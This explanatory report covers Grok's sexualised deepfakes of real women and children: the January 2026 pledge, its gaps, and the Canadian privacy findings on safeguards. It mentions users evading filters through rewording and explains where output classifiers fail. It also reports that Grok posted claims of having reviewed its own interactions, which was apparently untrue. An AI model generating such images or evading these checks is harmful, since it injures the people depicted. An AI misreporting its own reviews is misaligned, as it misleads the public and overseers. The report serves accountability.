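# xAI's pledge to stop sexualised deepfakes on Grok, and what it did about them

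## Grok's image tools and the events of December 2025 and January 2026

Grok is an AI chatbot made by xAI, a company Elon Musk founded, and it can also create and edit images and video. In the last days of December 2025, users of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most of the people pictured were women and girls, some of them children, and outside estimates put the number of images in the millions. On 14 January 2026, X's Safety account announced limits on what Grok would do with pictures of real people (the January pledge). Regulators, reporters and researchers have since been checking whether the limits hold.

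### What the terms cover

A sexualised deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image or video that shows an identifiable person in a sexual way. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the fullest official account of the affair, defines "deepfake" more broadly to include depictions of "real or fictional people or things". The investigation dealt only with sexualised images of real people. (PIPEDA is Canada's federal privacy law for businesses.) The Office also found that a faked picture is still the personal information of the person in it, because it appears to be about them.

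Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means intimate or sexual images of a person made or shared without that person's consent. It need not involve AI, so a leaked private photograph counts. Most sexualised deepfakes are NCII, but an adult can agree to one, and the Office noted that Grok's terms of use did not seem to forbid consensual ones. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of minors, and consent is no defence. US federal law treats sexualised deepfakes of minors as CSAM (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). The hard cases are pictures of adults in underwear or swimwear, which are unlawful in only some countries.

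### xAI, X and SpaceX

Musk's companies have merged in two steps. In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal worth $33 billion, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, including X. SpaceX, which Musk founded in 2002, makes rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet network. The purchase was part of a plan to put data centres in orbit, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The prospectus for SpaceX's share sale, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes both deals as "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the company being bought. He is SpaceX's chief executive and chairman, and the prospectus warns investors that he will be able to decide shareholder votes after the sale.

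The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the SpaceX deal changed only who owns X.AI Holdings Corp., the holding company under which X Corp. and xAI have been sister companies since March 2025. X Corp. still provides the social network, and xAI still develops Grok.

SpaceX became xAI's owner less than three weeks after the January pledge and inherited the legal and business risks from Grok's images. In its filing, SpaceX lists the allegations about non-consensual and child imagery among the risks to its business. It adds that inquiries into them could lead to a loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over Grok's images in November 2026.

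xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026), and Grok now operates under the SpaceXAI name (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo*, 2026). The promises and most of the evidence about them date from before the change.

### Three ways to reach Grok

People can use Grok through an account on X, a chat window inside X, or a separate app and website. All three have used the same image generator since mid-2025, but they differ in who runs them and, more importantly, in who sees the images. The details in the table come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

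| Route | Run by | Who can see an image | Creates images since |
|---|---|---|---|
| @Grok account, which replies to users in threads on X | xAI | Everyone who can see the thread; public by default | March 2025 |
| Grok on X, the chatbot built into the platform | X Corp. | The user, and anyone to whom the user gives the link | August 2024 |
| Standalone Grok, the app and Grok.com | xAI | The user, and anyone to whom the user gives the link | December 2024 |

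When a user tags @Grok in a public thread to ask for an image, the account posts it there as a reply, so the image is published as soon as it is made. On the other two routes, the image stays in a private conversation until the user shares its link or saves the file and posts it.

Outside researchers can collect and count @Grok's replies, but for Grok on X and Standalone Grok they have only their own test requests and whatever links become public. A fall in the number of sexualised images on X is therefore good evidence about @Grok's safeguards, but rather poor evidence about those on the other two.

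A restriction on Grok in one place does not necessarily apply elsewhere. On 9 January 2026, Grok was telling people on X that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app was still making images for free that day.

Because the images have shareable links, generating them also has to be distinguished from hosting them, which means keeping them available at a web address. A company could block every new abusive request and still serve last year's pictures to anyone with the link, or it could delete the old pictures and keep generating more. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (June 2026) is about hosting. A hosted file is evidence that Grok was still generating such images after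 January only if the file can be shown to have been made after that month.

### From the first image generator to the "Edit Image" button

Grok could not make pictures until August 2024, when xAI added Flux, an outside model from Black Forest Labs, for premium subscribers of X. Fortune (2024) attributed the "fun" that Musk advertised in that version of Grok to a deliberate lack of substantial guardrails.

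In December 2024 xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora. Aurora works somewhat like a chatbot, predicting the next piece of a sequence that mixes text with image data. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) advertised photorealism and realistic portraits of people, and said that users would soon be able to give Aurora their own pictures to alter.

In March 2025 xAI let the @Grok account generate images, and about a month later it let the account edit them, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. From roughly April 2025, an X user could ask in a public thread for a change to a picture and get the altered version back in the same thread. This was probably the step that mattered most for what followed, because the December abuse used the same mechanism about eight months later.

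Grok Imagine, the image and video generator that succeeded Aurora, was better than Aurora at keeping a person's face recognisable through an edit. The Office dates it to July 2025, but the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's “Grok Imagine”* (2025), a letter from more than a dozen advocacy groups to US authorities, gives 4 August, perhaps because xAI released it in stages.

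Grok Imagine came with "spicy mode", a video setting. Users could animate a still picture they had made with Grok in one of four modes, which Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* (2025) lists as custom, normal, fun and spicy. The spicy option appeared once the user had switched on adult content in the settings, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that signed the letter. By 7 August the generator was free to everyone. For the age check, users entered a year of birth, with 2000 already filled in, or, on the web, clicked a button.

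Accounts of what spicy mode allowed differ. Tom's Guide described partial nudity, with the most explicit material blurred. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reported that users found nudity slightly tricky to get, and that Grok Imagine generally accepted requests for real people, including celebrities, with some extra restrictions. A journalist at The Verge, quoted by the Consumer Federation of America, got uncensored topless video of a famous singer on the first attempt, without specifically asking for nudity. Most likely, the filter worked only some of the time.

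When the advocacy groups tested spicy mode on 11 August, it had one firm limit: it worked only on pictures that Grok had generated, not on photographs that users had uploaded. The generated pictures could still closely resemble a particular person. The groups thought little of this protection because xAI could remove it through what they called "a small moderation choice that can be made at any moment".

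The December images were mostly edits of real photographs, which spicy mode had excluded. Some later coverage confuses spicy mode with the December events. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, for instance, describes X as rolling back Grok's "spicy" image generation.

On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X, including other people's. Users could click it and type the change they wanted. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that users needed no permission from the person whose picture it was, and that the tool did not notify that person. Musk promoted the tool in a post on 25 December. Creative Bloq reproduced posts from 24 December in which users warned people not to share photographs of themselves on X and complained that they could not find a way to turn the feature off.

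### The trend and the first reactions

*Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found a growing number of users getting revealing images out of Grok between 20 and 22 December, before the button existed. Many news reports nonetheless said the button caused the flood. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the abuse that caused the outcry came primarily through @Grok, whereas the button sent users to Grok.com, where they could download the result or post it on X themselves. @Grok could already edit photographs, but the button made editing strangers' photographs easy and well known, which may have been enough to spread the practice.

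The trend took off between 28 and 31 December. Threads often began with a request for skimpier clothing and grew more explicit as others joined in. The targets ranged from celebrities to people with no public profile, and some of the images added violence or humiliation. xAI and X Corp. told the Canadian investigators that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with harmless-looking wording. Some surely did, but 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) describes people making such requests endlessly and in the open, in their feeds and replies, which suggests the safeguards were easy to get round.

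Both companies say they became aware of the problem on 28 December and began investigating that day. The @Grok account posted an apology the same day for a sexualised image of two young girls. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that another Grok post a few days later mentioned "lapses in safeguards" and urgent fixes. Such posts are weak evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or was doing, because the account generates replies to users. Musk first responded publicly on 2 January, by posting a laughing emoji.

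Governments responded quickly. On 2 January India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it had done about obscene content, and French prosecutors promised an investigation. Malaysia's communications regulator announced one the next day. On 5 January Ofcom, the British media regulator, said it had made urgent contact with X and xAI, and a European Commission spokesperson called the content illegal. By 9 January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had indicated he was open to banning X, according to Fortune (2026). The British government also said it would outlaw "nudification" tools, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to drop X from their app stores.

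Indonesia and Malaysia went further and imposed blocks by 11 January, but sources disagree on what they blocked. Harrison Dupré, summarising a BBC report in one line, says they banned access to X. Landers, Cuevas and Craig, reporting for PBS NewsHour on 16 January, say they banned the chatbot and that the Philippines did too. The narrower account, a ban on the chatbot, seems safer.

X published the January pledge on 14 January, when these blocks were in force and the British inquiry was under way. Canada's Privacy Commissioner opened his investigation of both companies the next day.

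## What xAI and X promised before June 2026

Between 28 December and the January pledge, much of what news reports presented as xAI's position was text generated by Grok. People at xAI and X made few statements, and those dealt mainly with what would happen to users. X made its first detailed public commitments about the tool on 14 January. They apply only to some versions of Grok, some acts and some countries.

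### Grok's apology and Musk's warnings

Grok apologised for the image of two young girls because a user asked it to, and xAI did not post the apology, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). The apology included the sentence "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues". Ars Technica could not reach xAI for comment, and on 2 January it found no official acknowledgement in the feeds of xAI, X Safety or Musk.

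Asianet Newsable reported that the phrase "lapses in safeguards" also came from Grok. On 1 January a user asked Grok whether it had sexualised pictures of children. In the answer, which Kotaku reproduced, Grok claimed to have "reviewed recent interactions" and found "isolated cases", though it is doubtful that it had carried out any such review. The same post mentioned ongoing improvements "to block such requests entirely". If xAI had written that, it would have been the most far-reaching promise of the month. xAI later told the Canadian investigators that it began looking into the problem on 28 December, so Grok's posts may have been roughly accurate, but nobody at the company had endorsed them.

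xAI's representatives did not answer Bloomberg's questions either. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that the images of minors apparently broke xAI's own usage policy.

The companies first commented officially on Saturday 3 January. Musk wrote that "anyone using Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. X Safety posted that it removes illegal content, including CSAM, and suspends accounts. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that X Safety neither apologised for what Grok could do nor announced any changes to Grok.

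Both statements tell users what they may not do and what happens if they do it, but neither commits Grok to refusing any requests. X could enforce its rules strictly and still let Grok make every picture users asked for, since enforcement begins after the picture exists. Musk's warning also covered only illegal content, which in most places does not include pictures of adults in swimwear. He did not explain who would impose the consequences. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Live Coverage*, pointed out that Musk might have meant X or xAI, or might have been leaving victims to find out which anonymous user had made the picture.

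The first public change to the tool was the paywall of 8 and 9 January, which limited the @Grok account's image functions to paying X subscribers. A spokesperson for the British prime minister's office responded that X had simply turned a feature that could create unlawful images into a paid extra, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down*. X disputed this, telling the advertising trade magazine Campaign that paying users could not edit people into revealing clothing either, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. But Harrison Dupré reported on 9 January that anyone who paid could still get Grok to undress people. Both accounts could be right if X had a block that often failed.

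Musk made two more remarks around the time of the pledge. On 14 January he wrote that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok: "Literally zero". The complaints were mostly about images of children in underwear or other revealing clothes, so his denial did not address them. TechSpot (2026) reported that on the same day he asked whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation" and invited replies. He was boasting about the filter, and reporters took up the invitation, but he did not commit xAI to anything.

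### The January pledge, clause by clause

X's Safety account posted the pledge on the evening of Wednesday 14 January, US time. Gizmodo called it "pretty confusing", with reason, because the rules depend on how a user reaches Grok and whether the user is altering a picture or making a new one. Adding to the confusion, the statement came from X, although xAI runs both the @Grok account and Standalone Grok.

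| Part of the pledge | Version of Grok | Act | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing block | @Grok account | Editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing | Everywhere |
| Paywall | @Grok account | Generating or editing any picture | Everywhere |
| Geoblock | @Grok account and Grok on X | Generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and the like | Only where such pictures are illegal |
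| Removal and reporting | Posts on X, whatever tool made them | Hosting | No limit given |

News reports quote the text in slightly different forms, perhaps because X revised the post. The differences matter most for the editing block.

**The editing block.** X wrote that it had "implemented technological measures" so that the @Grok account would no longer allow "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing", such as bikinis. It said this applied to all users, including those who pay. Harrison Dupré quotes X as saying that the block applies to the account "on X globally". The Associated Press version carried by PBS adds "underwear and other revealing attire".

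This is the strongest part of the pledge, because it is about what the tool will do and has no exception for countries where the pictures are legal. But the wording is loose. Read literally, "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing" could mean altering a photograph of someone already wearing a bikini. Jonathan Lewis, X's managing director in the UK, clarified the intended meaning to Campaign by giving "the issue of some users choosing to put people in bikinis" as his example. Campaign Asia reported that paying subscribers could still change the colour of someone's clothes or hair.

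The clause does not mention full nudity. X presumably thought that a ban on bikinis implied a ban on more revealing images, and elsewhere in the post it said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. But that phrase describes an attitude to content on the platform, and X attached no technical measure to it.

X reported the measures as already in place, so anyone could check the claim from that evening on. It did not claim that they would always work, promise to keep them in place for any length of time, or give figures that outsiders could use to judge them. One bad image from @Grok after 14 January would show that the measures had failed once, but it would take many to show that X had not put them in place at all or that they did little.

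X repeated that only paying subscribers could now create or edit images through the @Grok account. It called this "an extra layer of protection" that would help hold people accountable if they tried to abuse the account. The idea is that a subscription ties a request to an identifiable person. That may deter some people, but it doesn't block any particular image, and people can be held accountable only after the harm is done.

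X had put only the @Grok account behind the paywall, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* reported that image generation was now available only to paying subscribers. The Associated Press confirmed on Thursday morning that free users could still edit images with the "Edit Image" button on X and through Standalone Grok. Gizmodo also reached the image generator with a free account through the Grok tab on X. Neither finding shows a broken promise, because both involved tools outside the paywall.

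**The geoblock.** X wrote that it would now stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The geoblock covers Grok's private chat window inside X, which the editing block leaves out.

X published no list of jurisdictions, at least in the text that news outlets quote, so it was left to X to decide which countries' laws covered such pictures. That week, on 12 January, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told members of parliament that an offence of creating non-consensual intimate images would come into force within days. Campaign Asia understood the geoblock to include the UK if the planned law went ahead, and TechSpot reported that it did apply there. Outsiders could find out whether X applied the block in any other country only by trying the tool from there.

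A geoblock normally depends on where the user is, so a woman in a country that forbids such images may still find one of herself that a user abroad has made legally. If X switches the function off only where the law requires it, the function presumably stays on everywhere else, and no other clause in the pledge prevents that for Grok on X.

**Removal and reports to the police.** In the rest of the post, X wrote that it removes "high-priority violative content", such as CSAM and non-consensual nudity, takes "appropriate action" against accounts that break its rules, and reports accounts that seek child sexual exploitation material to law enforcement "as necessary". The quotations are from TechTRP's *X Announces Safety Updates, Geoblock Restricts Users From Generating Images Of People* (2026), which has one of the fuller versions of the text. According to the article, X also stressed that its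 existing rules on AI prompts and generated content had not changed.

This part of the pledge mostly describes what X was already doing, or was supposed to be doing. X gave no deadline for removals and did not define "high-priority" or "as necessary". The sentence about reports covers only child exploitation, so X did not undertake to report someone who digitally undresses an adult. A more general line said X would work with governments and law enforcement, again "as necessary". Lewis went further than the written pledge when he spoke to Campaign. He described permanent suspension for accounts that use prompts to make and share illegal content, and said X reports "any of these accounts" to the authorities. He can be held to that because he is a named executive who spoke on the record.

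There is some sign that the removals were real. India's government said that X had removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts after its complaints, according to Channels Television's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026). These removals came before the pledge, under the old rules.

### Standalone Grok and three hypothetical cases

The largest gap in the promises is Standalone Grok. The wording on the editing block and the paywall mentions only the @Grok account, and the sentence on geoblocking, as quoted in most reports, mentions only @Grok and "Grok in X". Sherwood News said X had not explained how the changes affected the standalone app, which then ranked fifth among free apps in Apple's App Store.

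Two accounts describe a wider geoblock. Harrison Dupré summarised the pledge as a commitment by both X and xAI to geoblock, and Campaign Asia wrote that the measure would also cover the Grok app. If they are right, xAI had promised to stop Standalone Grok from making such pictures where the law forbids them. No published account of the pledge includes a worldwide block on Standalone Grok.

xAI gave Canada's privacy commissioner a broader version, in which it extended its block on sexualised deepfakes to Grok on X and Standalone Grok on the day of the pledge. This makes a difference to how one judges later evidence. A sexualised edit that came out of Grok.com in February, in a country where it was legal, would break nothing that X had told the public. It would, however, be hard to square with what xAI told a regulator.

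Suppose a man with a paid subscription, living in a country with no law against such pictures, finds a colleague's holiday photograph on X. If he tags @Grok and asks for her in a bikini, Grok should refuse under the pledge. If he uploads the same photograph to Grok.com and makes the same request, nothing in the pledge rules it out, and he can then post the result on X himself. X might remove it as "unwanted sexual content", for which it also claimed zero tolerance, but a picture of an adult in a bikini is neither CSAM nor nudity, the two examples X gave of what it removes.

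Suppose a user opens the chat window inside X and asks for a picture of a well-known actress in her underwear, without supplying a photograph. This counts as generating an image. X promised to block such requests where the image is illegal and said nothing about them elsewhere. If the user uploads a photograph of the actress first, the request becomes an edit. The editing block does not mention this version of Grok, and the geoblock mentions only generating, so on the most literal reading neither clause covers the request, even in a country where the picture is illegal. X can hardly have meant that, and Campaign Asia took the geoblock to cover edits, but X could have made the rule clear by writing "make or alter".

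Finally, the pledge as reported did not commit either company to searching Grok.com for old material and deleting it. Every clause about the tool concerns new requests, and the removal clause concerns X's rules and platform. If Grok made a sexualised deepfake on 5 January, X could delete a post containing it while xAI kept serving the file from Grok.com to anyone with the link, and neither company would have broken the pledge. The investigations of June 2026 made this omission look more serious than it had in January, when nearly all the attention was on X.

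### How officials first responded

Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development" on 15 January but kept its formal investigation open. It said only that X "has said" it had implemented them, and it still wanted answers on what had gone wrong and what X was doing to fix it. Ofcom described the measures a little more generously than X had, saying they were against using the @Grok account to "create intimate images of people", whereas X had written about editing and revealing clothes.

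Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the European Commission commented before X published its statement, though other reports often present the comment as a reply to the pledge. The Commission had taken note of "additional measures" by X to ban Grok from generating sexualised images of women and children, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier promised to "carefully assess these changes". Either X had told the Commission about its plans in advance, or the Commission meant the earlier steps. Regnier was not judging the published wording in either case, and a general ban on sexualised images would have gone well beyond what X then announced.

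According to TechSpot, British ministers claimed "vindication". Keir Starmer had already told parliament he had been informed that X was acting to comply fully with British law. Lewis responded that X "always complies with the UK law", though the relevant offence was not yet in force.

Malaysia was the least satisfied. Its communications regulator had sent the companies notices on 3 and 8 January to remove offensive content, complained that they had not complied, and planned to take them to court. On 15 January the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said regulators had found that X's steps were "not done in totality". Channels Television reported that he offered to lift the block on Grok once X had switched off the generation of harmful content. Of the early official reactions, this condition comes closest to a test that X could pass or fail, because it depends on what Grok can still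 produce.

### Permitted nudity and the rules for users

The companies never promised to keep sexual images out of Grok altogether. TechCentral.ie's *X takes further steps to defuse Grok scandal* (2026) reported on 15 January that Musk was defending Grok's adult setting while X was announcing its limits on Grok. He wrote that, with the setting on, Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", in line with American R-rated films. xAI also warns users in its terms of service that Grok may generate "sexual situations", according to IBTimes UK.

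This is consistent with the pledge, which concerns only real people, but it depends heavily on Grok's ability to distinguish real people from imaginary ones. An uploaded photograph or a name in the request is a fairly reliable sign that the person is real. When a user only describes someone, the face Grok generates may be nobody's or may closely resemble a living woman's, and neither Musk nor X explained how Grok would tell the difference. xAI could have avoided part of this problem by banning all nudity.

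xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on 2 January 2025, forbids Grok users to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", to sexualise or exploit children, and to violate a person's privacy or right to publicity, meaning control over the use of their name and face. Users also may not bypass the safeguards unless xAI has approved it. Those who break the rules face action against their accounts, up to suspension or termination.

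That version has no clause on undressing people. The ban was clear enough for pictures of children, and many of the images users made in December broke it. It was much less clear for adults, because the most common request was for skimpier clothing and most people would not call a picture of a woman in a bikini pornographic. A victim could cite the privacy clause, but it is so general that few users would have read it as covering swimwear.

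A later version closes this gap. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force from 14 August 2026 and published under a newer company name, forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering someone's likeness in any other way to show them in an intimate or sexual context. August falls after the June investigations, but xAI had probably adopted the ban by May, though the evidence does not prove it. ConductAtlas, a database that tracks companies' terms, lists the ban under the policy's old xAI title in *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons*, and another of its entries says that policy was last updated on 11 May 2026. In June, IBTimes UK also quoted a ban on "causing harm or engaging in abusive activity", a phrase that is missing from the 2025 policy but is the heading above the undressing clause in the August text.

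As written, the ban on undressing is simpler and broader than anything in the January pledge, since it does not depend on the type of clothing or the law of the user's country. But it is a rule for users, and it does not remove the need for safeguards in Grok itself. If a user gets Grok to undress someone, the user has broken the policy, and the company can cite the ban. The clause adds nothing to what X had said in January about which requests Grok would refuse.

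The companies divided responsibility the same way when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada questioned them. They argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and X Corp. added that when someone instructs @Grok to make and post an image, the user initiates and determines any use of personal information. The Office rejected this, reasoning that although users supply the prompts and photographs, X Corp. and xAI are accountable for the output because they built the tool, host it and offer it as part of a business. On that view, even a clearly worded ban addressed to users cannot replace safeguards in the tool.

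## What changed, according to the Canadian privacy investigation

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, published his findings on Grok on 11 June 2026, almost five months after opening the case. They give the fullest dated list of what xAI and X Corp. changed, including several measures that the January pledge had not mentioned. Dufresne found that both companies had broken Canadian privacy law. He accepted that they had added safeguards, but found that they had not shown that these worked.

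### How the Commissioner investigated

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada relied mainly on written submissions from the two companies and on public material, such as news reports and outside studies. Its report describes no tests of Grok and no inspection of xAI's systems. The Office sent the companies its preliminary findings before publishing, and the final report includes their objections.

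The companies' statements are most credible where they reflect badly on the companies, because neither had any reason to make those up. xAI told the Office that it had no reliable way to count the harmful deepfakes made with Standalone Grok, and both companies said that they do not check whether the people in the pictures have consented. The dates of the safeguards are probably about right too, because xAI knows when it switched on a filter and would be taking a risk if it misled a regulator. But the dates don't show whether the filter stopped the images, and the Office had little evidence of that beyond the companies' word and what reporters and researchers had seen from outside.

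The Office considered the matter pressing, so it analysed the two companies together and published a single report. As a result, the findings seldom separate X Corp. from xAI, or the @Grok account from the two private versions. The investigation of xAI was new. The investigation of X Corp., which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) announced in January, expanded one that Dufresne had opened in February 2025 after a complaint.

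Both companies are American, and Dufresne could act only because they do business with people in Canada. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users there in April 2025, and xAI about 1.3 million in February 2026. Both figures count only users from whom the companies can earn money. X Corp. can also handle personal information about Canadians who use neither service, the Office added, and these people can appear in deepfakes as easily as anyone else.

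### The measures by date

The companies gave the Office roughly the following account of what they did and when.

| Date | What the companies did | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | xAI filtered requests and finished images, and checked files against lists of known CSAM. X Corp. had content rules, a reporting system and a process for removing posts | Grok's image tools; posts on X |
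| From 28 December 2025 | X Corp. started its crisis protocol. Both companies began "sweeps" for abusive material, with more in early January | Grok's images and the prompts behind them |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocked requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | @Grok account |
| 8 January | xAI and X Corp. put image generation behind a paywall | @Grok account |
| 14 January | xAI extended the block to the other versions, for all users | Grok on X and Standalone Grok |
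| 16 and 22 January | X Corp. issued stricter guidelines as part of new guidance and training for its safety staff | Posts on X |
| By March | xAI refined its classifiers. X Corp. suspended the worst offenders and reported some of them to the police | Classifiers: not specified; suspensions: accounts on X |
| By June | xAI improved its detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, and of images of minors | Not specified |
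| By June | xAI stopped non-paying users from making images and video in the Imagine tab, and limited what they could make in the Chat tab | Standalone Grok |
| By June | Both companies began further proactive checks for abusive material | X and other social media sites |

The dates of the two blocks are open to some doubt. xAI's date for the @Grok block is a day before Harrison Dupré reported that paying users could still get Grok to undress people, and reporters' tests after 14 January are hard to reconcile with a block on all three versions. xAI may well have switched on a filter on each date. But the Office's report describes xAI as preventing @Grok from responding to any prompt, or any attempt at circumvention, that would produce a sexualised deepfake of an identifiable person, which, if literally true, would have left xAI little to fix.

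The measures from after March have no exact dates, but they were probably introduced in the spring, because the companies described them as recent when responding to the preliminary findings. So xAI was still making substantial changes several months after X announced that the problem was under control.

### How the safeguards work

In the spring of 2026, a British House of Commons committee asked X what stopped people from using Grok for violence against women and girls. Wifredo Fernández, who handles government relations for X Corp. and xAI, answered for X Corp. in *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (2026). He described three layers of protection in Grok itself. xAI trains its models to recognise and decline harmful requests. It also gives them standing instructions, known as a system prompt, to refuse requests that show an intent to cause serious harm. Finally, it runs classifiers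 on users' inputs and the model's outputs.

It is odd that Fernández did not mention the January blocks, given the question. He wrote that the classifiers cover "certain risk categories", but did not say whether undressing adults is one of them. The standing instructions, as he described them, would not obviously help either, because someone who asks Grok to change the clothes in a photograph has not stated an intent to do serious harm.

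A classifier like this usually gives each item a score, and the company sets the threshold for acting on it. Fernández explained that for posts on X, a high score typically triggers automatic action and a lower one sends the post to a human reviewer. The classifier will make mistakes at any threshold, because lowering it to block more abusive requests also blocks more innocent ones. The Office doesn't explain how xAI "refined" its classifiers in the winter. xAI might have lowered the threshold or retrained the classifiers on the requests that got through in December, but outsiders can't tell which.

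People can get around filters on requests by rewording them, which the companies blamed for the December images. A filter on the finished picture should be harder to get around, because the wording of the request doesn't affect it. xAI said it had both kinds before December, and neither company seems to have explained why the filter on finished pictures missed so much. Part of the reason is probably that a picture of a woman in a bikini looks much the same whether she was wearing it in the original photograph or Grok added it. To catch the abuse, a program has to compare the result with the original or detect that the user asked for a change of clothes. xAI later worked on this. It improved its detection of clothing requests and told the Office that it was developing and testing a system that would take a prompt's context into account.

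Hash lists are an effective way to catch people who upload or share abuse images that investigators already know about. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from an image file and compares it with the hashes of those known images. xAI used the database of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, along with other lists. An image Grok has just made is not on any list, so hash lists could have done very little about the December images.

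The sweeps searched Grok's past outputs and users' requests. They can shorten the time an image stays online and help X identify accounts to suspend, but they cannot prevent the image from being made. Neither can X Corp.'s new staff guidance, though it should help moderators recognise abusive users sooner. X Corp. did not tell the Office what the guidance contained.

It is unclear how far anyone searched Grok.com. xAI told the Office that it was checking "social media sites", which would not normally include its own website. The Office's accompanying news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), refers more broadly to sweeps of the companies' platforms. These searches may or may not have covered images that users had left at unlisted links on Grok.com.

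The paywall makes users easier to identify and also reduces the number of people who can request images. The limits on Standalone Grok, which was still free in January, work similarly but are looser. The companies said that by June non-paying users had lost the Imagine tab but could still make some images in the Chat tab. Limiting the number of images lowers the total but doesn't change what Grok will do with any one request.

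### The claim that violations fell by half

In March 2026 X Corp. told the Office that its response had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by approximately half. This is the only figure in the Commissioner's findings for the effect of the January measures. The Office objected that it was unclear what total X Corp. had halved, and therefore how many sexualised deepfakes Grok was still producing.

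The significance of X Corp.'s comparison depends heavily on its starting point, and its wording would fit either of two invented examples. If it had counted 100,000 violations in the last week of December and 50,000 in a week of February, Grok would still have been producing abusive images in very large numbers. If it had counted 200 in a quiet week of November and 100 in a week of February, Grok would have been committing fewer violations than before the scandal.

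X Corp. was presumably counting only posts that it had found and judged to break its rules, so the total would depend partly on how thoroughly it searched. The sweeps and the better classifiers should have turned up posts that X would earlier have missed, so the real fall could have been larger than half. But the paywall alone could have produced a fall, because fewer people could make requests, even if Grok had become no better at refusing paying users. AI Forensics, a nonprofit whose samples the Office cites, found a much steeper drop by mid-January in the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing, which suggests that X Corp. was measuring something else or comparing different periods.

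The figure is also hard to reconcile with what xAI said about 8 January. If xAI had stopped @Grok from responding to such requests, violations by Grok on X should have fallen to almost nothing, but the reported fall was only half. X Corp.'s count may have included content the block did not cover, such as sexual images of invented people. If it did not, the figure suggests that many images were still getting through the block.

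Bryant's article for an association of privacy professionals, *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, presents the 50 per cent reduction as a fact, without attribution. Dufresne did not dispute the figure at his press conference, but he said the reduction was too small: "Reducing it by half, to me, is not enough." He wanted the number of images down to zero or almost zero. That standard is demanding for any filter, but natural for a regulator who regards each image as a breach of somebody's privacy.

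The Office asked both companies for a breakdown of the harmful deepfakes that Grok had made of adults and of minors. xAI said it had no reliable method for producing one, so there was no figure for Standalone Grok. X Corp. answered that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images after reports from users in Canada. That is far below outside estimates in the millions, but it leaves out everything that Canadians did not report and everything that X did not place in those two categories, which may well include most pictures of adults in swimwear.

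This gap matters more than the vagueness of X Corp.'s claim, because if xAI can't count the images people make in private on Standalone Grok, nobody can say whether people are making fewer of them.

xAI does keep one relevant count. In a letter of 22 April to Chuck Grassley, who chairs the judiciary committee of the US Senate, Fernández (2026) wrote that xAI had sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation in 2025, and more than 127,000 so far in 2026. That is about three times as many per day. The increase could reflect more abuse or better detection. It might also include some repeats: NCMEC had complained in late 2025 that xAI's reports lacked useful details, and by 10 January xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. Fernández did not separate images that Grok had made from files that users had uploaded, and the reports do not cover adults. They are of some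 use to the police, particularly now that xAI includes names, contact details and IP addresses where it has them, but they don't show how often Grok's safeguards fail.

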